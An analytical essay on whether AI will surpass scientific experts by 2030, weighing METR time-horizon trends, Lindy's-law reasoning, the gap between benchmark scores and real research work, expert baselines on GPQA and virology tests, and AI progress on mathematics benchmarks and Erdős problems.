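METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 could have been a fluke. A participant in a discussion under *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* argued that it was out of line with the model's results on other benchmarks. In the same thread, someone who had bet the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo that horizons would plateau before 8 hours conceded that they now expected to lose.

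The later figures also have problems. METR changed its tasks in January 2026, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion puts it at about 5.4 hours, which is barely within the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 of 5 to 66 hours. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* repeats METR's warning that the figure for Claude Mythos Preview is noisy, and the figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from press reports about another set of tasks. Still, 16 hours is about three times the adjusted ceiling, and 40 hours is more than seven times. Errors in the task set would have to be very large, and all in the same direction, for the curve to fit.

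The second model has done little better. METR's old trend, extended from Codex Max, reaches between five and six hours at the beginning of July 2026, when the two forecasts diverge. Reasoning is then at about half its ceiling and the base is probably near its ceiling, so their product can only roughly double, to about 11 hours, or 17 after the adjustment for new tasks. Both figures are less than half a working week. Ge and colleagues also suggest that growth could be linear. The horizon rose by about ten minutes a month from o3 to Codex Max, and at that pace it would have been under five hours in November 2026.

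These results refute the particular curves, but not the idea that growth depends on a succession of new methods. OpenAI's figures on pretraining, which measure something close to Ge and colleagues' "base", give that idea some support. They suggest a stall that lasted until GPT-5.2, much as the second model assumes. But a sigmoid that has flattened cannot start rising again, so the model would need a third technology to explain the large improvement that thezvi sees between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

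AI's help with AI research may be another such addition. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. After examining the company's internal data for 11 weeks, METR ruled out extra computing power as the explanation and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that the estimate concerns well-specified tests and that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public version, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

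Growth also probably does not need breakthroughs as big as reasoning. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers at Google DeepMind, attributes the steady gains in the efficiency of AI algorithms largely to many small improvements. In the theorem's terms, growth would then be a product of hundreds of minor sigmoids, with new ones continually added. Such a product could still level off, but forecasters would have no single last inflection to look for.

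### How long an unexplained trend lasts

The blogger Scott Alexander answered Ge and colleagues in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, but thinks forecasters tend to predict the slowdown too soon. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they went on falling. Energy forecasters kept predicting that the growth of solar power was about to stall. Alexander puts the sigmoid fitted to METR's data at the top of this list.

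He picked these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so the cases cannot show how often such predictions fail. His own post includes a trend that did level off, the airspeed record. It rose through three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits, and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next one. This closely resembles Ge and colleagues' picture of staggered technologies. The disagreement is over whether AI has already reached the last technology in its own series.

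Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will level off is to understand the process behind it, as an epidemiologist can forecast the end of an epidemic from the number of people still to be infected. Where nobody understands the process, he uses Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will last, on average, about as long again as it already has.

The rule follows from one assumption. Suppose a trend has lasted A years and will last T years in total. If nothing marks out the present moment, then the fraction of the trend's life that has passed, A/T, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend survives another t years only if T is greater than A + t, which is the same as A/T being less than A/(A + t). The chance of that is A/(A + t), so:

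P(break within t years) = 1 − A/(A + t)

Alexander dates the present era of AI from 2019, which makes A seven years. The chance of a break within two years is then 1 − 7/9, or 22%, the figure he gives. Within four years it is 1 − 7/11, or 36%. It reaches 50% at seven years, so the trend lasts "on average" as long again if the average is a median. The mean is infinite under this formula because a few extremely long-lived trends dominate it.

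The answer depends heavily on the start date. In December 2026 the trend that began in 2019 is nearer eight years old than seven, which lowers the chance of it breaking within four years to about a third. Counting from 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet transformed image recognition, gives 14 years and a chance of 22%. Counting from the start of the faster growth in early 2024 gives not quite three years and a chance of nearly 60%. All of these are reasonable descriptions of "the trend", and the rule gives no basis for choosing between them. They also differ in what would count as a break. If the faster growth ended and the slower growth since 2019 resumed, the 2024 trend would have broken but the 2019 trend would not.

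AI could also pass the experts even if the trend breaks, because the break could be upwards, as METR's was in 2024, or come too late to matter. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon of 40 hours grows to one working year in about 20 months, and the rule with A = 7 gives a 19% chance of a break before then. At a doubling time of seven months, this growth takes 39 months and the chance of a break is 32%. So even if every break stopped growth permanently, under this rule the horizon would more likely than not reach a working year by 2030, though only on tasks like METR's.

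Forecasters also know something about what drives AI progress, which weakens the case for using the rule at all. Genewein and colleagues break the growth in computing available to AI into three factors. Each year, hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three. Together, these multiply effective computing power by roughly ten. A forecaster can examine the causes of each factor separately, such as the money available to pay for it. Much less is known about how computing power translates into ability. Genewein and colleagues think exponential growth in computing power could produce anything from linear to exponential growth in ability.

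Alexander asks people who predict a plateau either to model these causes or to accept the rule. Ge and colleagues offer a model, but they drew its two parts from the same horizons they were trying to explain. It also includes no measure of spending, hardware or algorithms that anyone could check independently.

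## The view that test scores overstate scientific expertise

People who hold this third view can accept every estimate on METR's chart and still doubt that AI is close to passing scientists. They argue that a test measures only part of an expert's work, so a system can beat the expert's score well before it can do the expert's job. Their argument doesn't depend on growth stopping. Second Thoughts points out that by 2018 language models were outscoring people on a reading comprehension test while remaining useless for most tasks, and people who hold this view think something similar is happening now.

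People who hold this view differ over what the tests miss. In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to change work over decades, because people and organisations are slow to put new abilities to use. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, thinks the main problem is reliability. Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, compares test-based forecasts with records of how AI performs inside the companies that build it. Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerns how fast people adopt AI, so it could be right even if AI surpasses experts by 2030. The other three arguments bear more directly on whether AI will surpass experts by then.

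### Why tests favour tidy tasks

Benchmarks need a cheap and consistent way to mark answers, which rules out much professional work. Lee notes that real workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and people, that goals may change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree afterwards about how well the work went. He expects these complications to matter more as AI takes on tasks that last weeks or months.

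METR acknowledged the problem in its original study, and Witkin quotes its list of five differences between its tasks and real ones. Software scores every METR task, and the AI never has to work with or against other agents. It rarely has to economise on a scarce resource, a single mistake seldom ruins the result, and the environment mostly changes only when the AI acts. Laboratory work is often the opposite. A biologist with one frozen tissue sample cannot repeat a failed step, and living cells keep growing or dying while the biologist decides what to do.

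No model in that study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin argues that METR should have made this its headline result. But the study covers only models up to early 2025, when the best 50% time horizon was about an hour, so the result is a poor guide to what models can do now.

How companies train models probably widens the gap between test scores and scientific expertise. Reinforcement learning suits code and mathematics, where software can check the answer. Newsroom America reports that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Benchmark builders and model trainers both need tasks they can grade, so scores can rise faster than ability at the rest of a scientist's work, even if no one cheats.

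Developers could also tailor a model's training to one particular test. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR's chart relied on only 14 tasks lasting roughly one and a half to three and a half hours, and that METR had published descriptions of the collection they came from. Most of them were cybersecurity exercises or machine-learning problems, so a company could buy or generate training data that closely resembled them. Witkin adds that about a third of the tasks in the collection had public solutions, which models may have seen in training. METR has since added many new tasks, so these details matter less for its latest estimates.

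More realistic tasks may not solve the problem. Hundreds of experts helped OpenAI build GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from real jobs. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) praises its realism but argues that predicting automation from complex benchmarks is fundamentally flawed. It compares the approach to looking for something under a streetlight because the light is good there, even though it was lost elsewhere.

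### The judgement that scientists still supply

Much of what makes someone an expert is hard to grade. Scientists choose their problems, and whether they chose well may not be clear for years. They have skills, such as seeing at a glance that a cell culture is unhealthy, that they may be unable to put into words, so models cannot easily learn them from text. When an instrument gives a strange reading, they have to decide whether it is a discovery or a fault.

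Experts are also accountable for their errors, which can damage their reputations and sometimes lose them their licences. This accountability is a social role more than an ability. It gives hospitals and journals a reason to keep people in charge, but it doesn't imply that AI will be worse at the science.

OpenAI's researchers use AI agents every day in their own research, but they mostly delegate execution. In OpenAI's September figures, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Staff still think they are better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes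 that take people considerable effort to correct.

OpenAI also asked its researchers who had supplied the main ideas behind two recent models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports that for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers credited people with every idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, those who worked on later training and on safety monitoring also credited people. But researchers on pretraining said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said their main idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change, and another had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

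These opinions come from people with an interest in their own judgement remaining valuable. The same researchers rate the agents highly as assistants. In one poll, 27 of 28 preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer who had a model from 2024.

METR's November update provides some evidence from outside the companies. Besides having models design evaluations, METR asked them to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the move towards more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He added that a fuller understanding would take much more work. Neither test involved laboratory science, and agents' results on whole scientific projects are separate evidence.

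### Reliability over many steps

In May 2026, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that succeeding half the time is a low bar and that there were no data for success rates of 95% or 99%. According to Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI*, real tasks often require at least 95%.

METR's logistic curve gives a rough idea of how much a stricter standard would shorten the horizon. In early 2025 the best models had a horizon of about one hour at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. On a curve through those two points, the odds of success equal the 50% horizon divided by the length of the task. For a 15-minute task the odds are 4 to 1, which is 80%. A 95% success rate requires odds of 19 to 1, which limits the task to about three minutes, and a 99% rate limits it to 36 seconds. The last two figures are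 extrapolations from the curve, since nobody had measured them.

Small risks also accumulate over a long project. Suppose that a project has 20 steps, that all of them must succeed, and that an AI system has a 95% chance at each. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing the project is:

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

The system fails at almost two projects in three, although it rarely fails at any one step. To complete 95% of the projects, it would need a success rate of about 99.7% at each step.

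This calculation treats every error as final, but an agent can run its code, read the error message and fix the bug. If it fixes four out of five errors, the failure rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of completing the project rises to 82%. The steps may not be independent either. If one weakness causes most of the errors, they will cluster in a few projects. In the extreme case, all the errors occur in the same 5% of projects and the other 95% succeed.

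METR's time horizons already reflect any corrections agents make during a task. These horizons have grown from minutes to days since 2023, so agents must now make far fewer errors or catch far more of them. But an agent can correct only the errors it notices. A failed software test shows up in seconds, whereas a chemist may not learn for months that a reagent was contaminated. The 36% figure is probably too pessimistic for programming, but may be closer for experiments whose errors stay hidden. Scientists make hidden errors too, so a fair comparison needs their success rate over the same 20 steps.

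### Workplace data from OpenAI and Google

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) compared benchmark-based forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's figures on their own research. He put the 80% horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with 80% reliability, at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal tasks and nine minutes for Google's. Estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index were 33 and 41 times longer, or roughly nine hours and six hours. The forecast in the original *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, was too high by a factor of more than 100.

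The OpenAI figure comes from the company's posts on research acceleration. As OpenAI explained in September, it uses an AI classifier to judge whether an agent did what a researcher asked, and groups tasks by how long it estimates a person would need. It leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. The November post extended the series to October, using what Naam describes as an updated method. Even on tasks of two to four hours, the agents' success rate in October was well below 80%, so the 80% horizon must be much shorter than two hours.

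For Google, Naam used a similar chart, covering a single period, that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The model's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated Google's AI research from end to end, but is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved.

At Anthropic, by contrast, METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Agents that were good only at tests should not have sped up the research. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the gain. METR also measured the progress with an index built from test scores, so even a true doubling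 would not show that the models had gained scientific judgement.

Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards because the raw success rate understates what the models can do. Researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible requests, and the agents' tools sometimes fail. He says the size of the adjustment makes little difference to his conclusions.

Impossible requests can make an agent's measured 80% horizon much too short. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent must complete 89% of the possible requests to complete 80% of all requests. Its odds of success on a possible request must then be 8 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. On the curve from early 2025, this makes the measured 80% horizon half as long as it should be, while the 50% horizon is only a fifth too short.

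### Whether the two measures are comparable

Naam's benchmark figures come from the rule of thumb that converts index points into time horizons, not from METR measurements. The rule is applied to models stronger than those METR had tested when it was drawn up. The highest 80% horizon on the METR chart he reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, less than half of Naam's ratio of 33. The true ratio in October may have been higher than 15, since the best models had improved since Mythos Preview.

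The hours may also not be comparable, since METR's full paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), bases its times on people who were new to each task. A researcher who knows the project can be much quicker, up to ten times quicker by one estimate Naam cites. If OpenAI's time estimates assume such a researcher, METR's four hours could correspond to as little as 24 minutes, which is not far from 16.

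This would explain much of the gap even if the tests had missed no weakness in the models. The forecast would still be in doubt, however, because it concerns experts who know their own projects. METR's time horizon overstates how well AI compares with them, even if it is accurate for newcomers.

Differences in the tasks could bias the comparison either way. METR gives every model a fixed set of tasks, while OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give their agents. They may keep the hardest work for themselves, which would make the agents look better than they are, or use an agent mainly when they are stuck, which would make the agents look worse. A task can also count as a success when a person helped. OpenAI reported in September that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI also excludes tasks with uncertain outcomes, which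 probably removes many of the tasks that depend most on judgement, so its workplace data may have some of the same bias as a benchmark.

### Whether the gap is growing

A constant gap of 33 times would only delay a forecast, by 18 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months or by almost three years if it doubles every seven months. Todd makes this kind of argument in reply to sceptics in *The most important graph in AI*. He notes that METR found messier tasks harder for AI but saw a similar rate of improvement on them, so AI should still become able to do them, but later. However, none of METR's tasks was as messy as original research, which is the work that matters most here, so this evidence does not extend to it.

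Naam sees a growing gap in the data, which would mean slower growth at real work. In rough curves through OpenAI's March and October figures, the 50% horizon doubled every five months, while the 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double. If the benchmark horizon doubled every 3.6 months over the same period, the gap grew by a factor of 1.5 at 50% success and 3 at 80%.

The result at 80% is fragile. The table repeats the calculation assuming that a fixed share of requests is impossible, and gives the 80% horizon for the rest.

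| Share of impossible requests | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months |
| 15% | 17 minutes | 34 minutes | 7 months |

These figures extrapolate from tasks of several hours, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the minutes. In every row, doubling takes longer than 3.6 months, which supports Naam, but allowing for a modest share of impossible requests removes more than half of the slowdown.

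Growth is also harder to judge because researchers may have changed what they delegate to agents. Real growth was even slower if they delegated easier tasks over time, but faster if they gave better models harder tasks of the same length. OpenAI also tightened the security of its research systems in July, which may have held agents back during the months that Naam compares.

The data therefore suggest that the gap widened in 2026 at 80% success, but only slightly or not at all at 50%. However, they cover only seven months at one company, and Google's single period cannot show a trend. The choice of success rate greatly affects the forecast for 2030. If OpenAI's horizon at 50% success doubled every five months, it would grow from 2.2 hours to a working year in about 49 months, reaching that length in November 2030. At 80% success, the same pace would take the horizon from 16 minutes to only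 a working month by August 2030. If it doubled only every 19 months, it would not reach a working month until about 2041.

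## Scientific questions: how models compare with experts

Written questions allow a cleaner comparison than company records, because experts and models can take the same test. On most such tests in biology, chemistry and physics, the best models now score well above people with PhDs in the subject. But many of the human scores come from small or badly documented samples, so the results may not show that AI has passed experts at answering scientific questions.

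### GPQA Diamond and its two expert baselines

Specialists wrote GPQA's 448 questions so that a web search would not reveal the answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from other fields scored 34%, although they could use the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes on average. People who held or were working towards PhDs in the relevant field scored 65%. GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions that two experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

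| Model | Announced | Score on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 39% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 51% |
| o1 | September 2024 | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 95% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 96% |

OpenAI reports the scores of GPT-4, GPT-5.2 and, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), GPT-4o and o1. The two newest scores are independent measurements from Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% amounts to about seven wrong answers in 198, so the test can measure little further improvement. Vals AI no longer runs it on new models, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls it clearly saturated. Epoch AI suggests replacing such tests with ones that use images, take longer, are harder to mark, or contain questions no expert can yet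 answer. Tests of the last kind would have no human baseline.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group that has collected human scores on AI tests, lists two expert scores for the Diamond questions. Experts who checked the questions while the test was being developed scored 81.2%, and PhD-level experts whom OpenAI recruited to take the finished test scored 69.7%.

The higher score is probably inflated, because the checkers' own answers decided which questions entered the Diamond set. Suppose every expert had a 65% chance of answering any question correctly. If only the questions that two experts got right were kept, those two would score 100% on them, while a third expert would still score 65%. Because some questions are actually harder than others, the third expert would do better than 65%, but still worse than the first two. The checkers' actual score was well below 100%, so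 the selection must have allowed some exceptions. Selection also explains why non-experts score 21.9% on the Diamond set, which is worse than guessing.

OpenAI's experts had no part in choosing the questions, so 69.7% is the fairer baseline in that respect. But OpenAI reports only that they had PhDs, not how many there were, how much time they were given or what they could look up. Artificial Analysis quotes a third figure, 65%, beside its Diamond scores, but this is the experts' score on all 448 questions, so the comparison makes the models' lead look too large.

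In September 2024 o1 became the first model to outscore OpenAI's experts. OpenAI cautioned that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects, and the scores by subject support that. o1 scored 93% in physics, 69% in biology and 65% in chemistry, so its overall lead came from physics. The best models passed the higher baseline, 81.2%, in early 2025. The choice of baseline therefore changes the date when models overtook experts by only about six months, and the best models are now ahead on both.

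### Private and harder tests

Anyone can download the GPQA questions, so companies may have trained models on them, deliberately or not. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, avoids this problem by writing its own questions and keeping them private. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes one set in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry.

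In 2022 the best model scored 40% lower than the biology experts. Models overtook the experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored 60% higher than them, with about 61% of the marks. The lead in chemistry was smaller. On questions about failed experiments, the best scores were almost 90% higher than the experts'. These results cover models released up to October 2025, so the lead has probably grown since.

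The Institute's comparison has two weaknesses. First, its experts were PhD holders or "equivalent professionals", a group that could include someone with four years in biosecurity policy, who may know little about laboratory technique. Second, language models marked the troubleshooting answers, and they might give higher marks to the long, thorough answers that other models write. The Institute says that checking its automatic markers remains a significant part of its work.

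The Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in 2025, has 322 questions on practical virology. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own sub-fields, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the test. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%. It outperformed every expert who had taken the test, though many of them had answered only some of the questions.

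SecureBio has also tried to test the knowledge of leading specialists with World Class Bio, a set of 96 questions about biology that only a handful of people in the world know. The same version of GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%. GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 63.2% on the questions it answered, but it refused about one in six. Only one expert did better than GPT-5.5, and that person answered just two questions, both correctly. Someone who knows half the answers would have a one-in-four chance of doing the same.

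Models did much worse on Humanity's Last Exam. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, the company Scale AI and nearly 1,000 contributors, describes how they rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models could not answer, and the public exam contains 2,500 of the submissions. GPT-4o scored only 2.7%, which is expected because it was one of the models used to filter the questions. McKenna (2025) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI's deep research agent reached 26.6% in February 2025, and GPT-5 later scored 25.3%.

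Those scores do not show that AI was behind experts in 2025, because the exam has no human baseline. A baseline for the whole exam would mean little anyway, because the questions cover many subjects, with 41% on mathematics and only 7% on chemistry.

The models frequently gave wrong answers to the exam with great confidence, a weakness that their scores alone don't show. Each model rated its confidence in every answer. The typical gap between that confidence and how often the model was right was 50 percentage points for GPT-5 and more than 70 for the other models. This matters because scientists often need to know when a question is beyond them. Nobody measured the same gap in experts, though, so it is unknown how much better they would have done.

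### People as test-takers on a scale built for AI

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to combine the scattered human scores by adding groups of people to Ho and colleagues' capability index, treating each group as another model. Fitting the index then placed each group on the same capability scale as the models.

| Group | Capability | Nearby model |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Just below Claude 3 Opus |
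| Domain expert | 2.54 | Equal to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Above GPT-5, at 2.81 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | |

A skilled generalist here often has a PhD in a different field. On this scale, which the lab published in March 2026, the best models passed domain experts in 2025. The lab forecast that models would reach the level of the top performers in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

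The forecast assumes that capability will keep rising at a constant rate. It rose by about one unit between Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, released a little over a year later. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was 1.7 units short of the top performers, a gap that would take roughly two years to close at that pace.

The human data behind the calculation are much weaker than the narrow interval suggests. The domain-expert tier rests on three scores, two of which are the GPQA Diamond baselines. The third is for MMLU, an older and broader test, whose creators estimated how experts would do but did not measure it. The top-performer tier rests on two scores, one from the best player on GeoBench, which tests how well people can work out where a photograph was taken, and one from a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist who took a mathematics test.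 So October 2027 is a poor guide to when AI will pass leading biologists or chemists, even at answering questions.

One reader objected that AI clearly hadn't surpassed domain experts, since those experts still had jobs. The lab replied that it meant only that experts who took these tests in limited time had done worse than leading models.

### Why one scale was not enough

The lab had to leave out eight of the 38 benchmarks to get a sensible ranking of human groups. With all 38 included, the average person ranked above the domain experts. In the index, a benchmark's difficulty depends mainly on how badly models do on it. Models did badly on some puzzles that almost anyone can solve, so those puzzles were rated as very hard and the people who solved them as very able. Average people had mostly taken tests of that kind, while experts had mostly taken difficult science tests.

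The lab's later version, from the end of August 2026, therefore gives every model and every human group four abilities instead of one:

expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

The four θs are the test-taker's abilities, and the four a's are the weights of those abilities on a particular benchmark. The term d is the benchmark's difficulty, and g is the score from guessing. On a test with four options per question, g is 0.25, and a test-taker whose weighted abilities add up to the difficulty should score 62.5%, halfway between guessing and full marks. A strong ability can make up for a weak one because the formula adds them.

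The lab named each of the four axes after the benchmarks that depended on it most. The axes cover scientific knowledge and reasoning, abstract puzzles ("fluid intelligence"), long tasks, and older question-and-answer tests.

On scientific knowledge, the best models outperformed all nine human groups, with probabilities between 85% and 95%. On abstract puzzles, they were probably ahead of average people but behind domain experts. If the trend stayed linear, they would reach the experts in spring 2027 and the top performers in mid-2028. The study predates GPT-6 Astra, so the experts' lead may already be smaller.

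Other evidence on visual reasoning is mixed. Models do poorly on some picture puzzles but well on some scientific images. Epoch AI laid out the labelled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the manual, and asked at which step each part is first used. In spring 2026 the top models got about 40% right. But on the AI Security Institute's questions about laboratory photographs, models had already passed experts in mid-2025.

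The four-axis estimates come from very little data. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score. The lab had to estimate four abilities for each test-taker from an average of about six scores. Many combinations of abilities fitted those scores equally well, and without further assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced different axes.

The lab therefore assumed that domain experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, that committees are at least as good as their members, and that a new model usually improves on the previous one in its family. All ten runs then agreed on the axes, but four placed the human groups differently. In those four, models were still behind the average person at abstract puzzles and were about to overtake every human group at long tasks. The human groups' positions moved by an average of only 0.04 units on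 scientific knowledge, compared with 2.71 on long tasks.

The scientific axis has a different problem. It places every model released since 2023 above all the human groups, but GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond, far below either expert baseline, so at least some of those placements must be wrong. This is probably because the axis also depends heavily on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. Chemists with PhDs in the relevant field scored 43% on its chemistry questions, while the best model scored 81%. The lab says the axis reflects broad recall more than the ability to do science. Comparisons between people and models on individual tests are better evidence.

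### Which flaws could reverse the result

Wei and colleagues (2025), whose work the lab cites, concluded that human baselines are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support reliable comparisons with AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, lists details a report should include, among them how many people took part, how the testers recruited them, and under what conditions they worked. OpenAI's description of its GPQA experts includes none of these three details.

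*SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting experimental results, used a better baseline. It matched each expert to questions in the expert's own area. The experts answered every question twice, first without background information and then with it, as the models did. The group was probably small, since the published percentages, such as 74.4% with doctorates, fit a total of 39 people.

Small samples alone cannot explain the models' lead. If ten experts took a test and their scores typically differed from the average by 15 points, that average would be uncertain by about ten points in either direction. The best models lead by 15 or 27 points on GPQA Diamond, depending on the baseline, by about 23 on the Institute's biology questions and by 30 on the virology test. Chance would have to produce large errors on separate tests, all in the models' favour.

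Poor motivation is a more serious objection because it lowers the experts' scores on every test. But it is unlikely to explain the whole gap on GPQA Diamond, where OpenAI's experts got 30 in every 100 questions wrong and GPT-6 Astra got about four wrong. The experts who checked the questions got 19 in 100 wrong, even though the selection of questions favoured them.

Wrong answers in the marking key usually lower the scores of both experts and models, since anyone who knows the right answer loses a mark. They help AI only where models give the same wrong answers. On the full GPQA set, leaving out questions that the experts judged flawed in retrospect raised their score from 65% to 74%. A similar gain on the Diamond set would raise the higher expert baseline to about 90%, which is still below the best models.

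The problem is bigger on Humanity's Last Exam, where experts disagreed with the answer key 15.4% of the time in an audit and about 18% of the time in a review of biology, chemistry and health questions. If the experts who disagreed are right, a model that scores well above 85% has probably seen the answers.

Leaked questions could explain much of the lead on GPQA Diamond. A model that could answer 70% of the questions without having seen them would need to have memorised the answers to almost nine-tenths of the rest to score 96%, which is conceivable for a test that has been public for three years. But leaks cannot explain the Institute's results, because its questions are private. Models overtook biology experts on those questions in early 2024, months before o1 overtook OpenAI's experts on GPQA.

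Experts might beat the models if they had more time and help. If five experts each scored 81%, made independent mistakes and took a majority vote, they would get about 95%, almost level with the best models. Five experts who each scored 70% would get only 84%. Real experts tend to find the same questions hard, so they would gain less from voting, but they could also discuss the questions and look things up. Experts have even more room to improve on the open-ended tests, where they scored below 50%. With a week in a library, they might well beat a model that answered in minutes, although the model could also be given more time and a search engine.

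Some experts may also have scored lower because they were tested outside their speciality. That cannot explain the virology result, because those experts answered questions from their own sub-fields and still averaged 22%. But a sub-field is far broader than the problem a leading specialist has spent ten years on. World Class Bio comes closest to testing such specialists, and the only expert who beat the model in it answered two questions. The evidence is therefore strong that AI has passed the typical PhD holder at answering set questions in biology, chemistry and physics, but it does not show that AI knows more than leading specialists about their own problems.

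## Mathematics: from competition problems to open ones

Mathematics allows AI to be compared with leading specialists, because it has many open problems that none of them has solved. It also provides the best evidence for the view that AI is improving exponentially and will pass experts by 2030. In little more than two years, AI systems went from just missing gold at a competition for school students to proving theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades.

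### From the Olympiad to FrontierMath

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school pupils, have nine hours over two days to solve six problems. In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on a problem. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind worked in ordinary English, kept to the contestants' time limit and scored 35 points, enough for gold. About a tenth of the contestants also won gold, and five solved all six problems.

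Those contestants were teenagers, so the result is weak evidence about how AI compares with professionals. Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark is a better test because its hardest problems were "designed to be solvable only by top human experts" (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath*). When Epoch AI launched the hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that it then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

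The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected version in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. But the errors explain little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% on the whole tier would have been only about 9% on the remaining problems.

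Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI, whose model got the top score, funded the creation of the original test. Each problem also has a known answer, so at least its author could already solve it. A perfect score shows that a model can match many specialists on problems they have already solved, but not that it can solve an open problem.

### Erdős problems and a false start

Open problems test that, provided they really are open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, they had misread a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who marked a problem as "open" when he personally knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found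 published solutions that Bloom had missed, which was useful, but it had proved nothing new. The researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of their posts.

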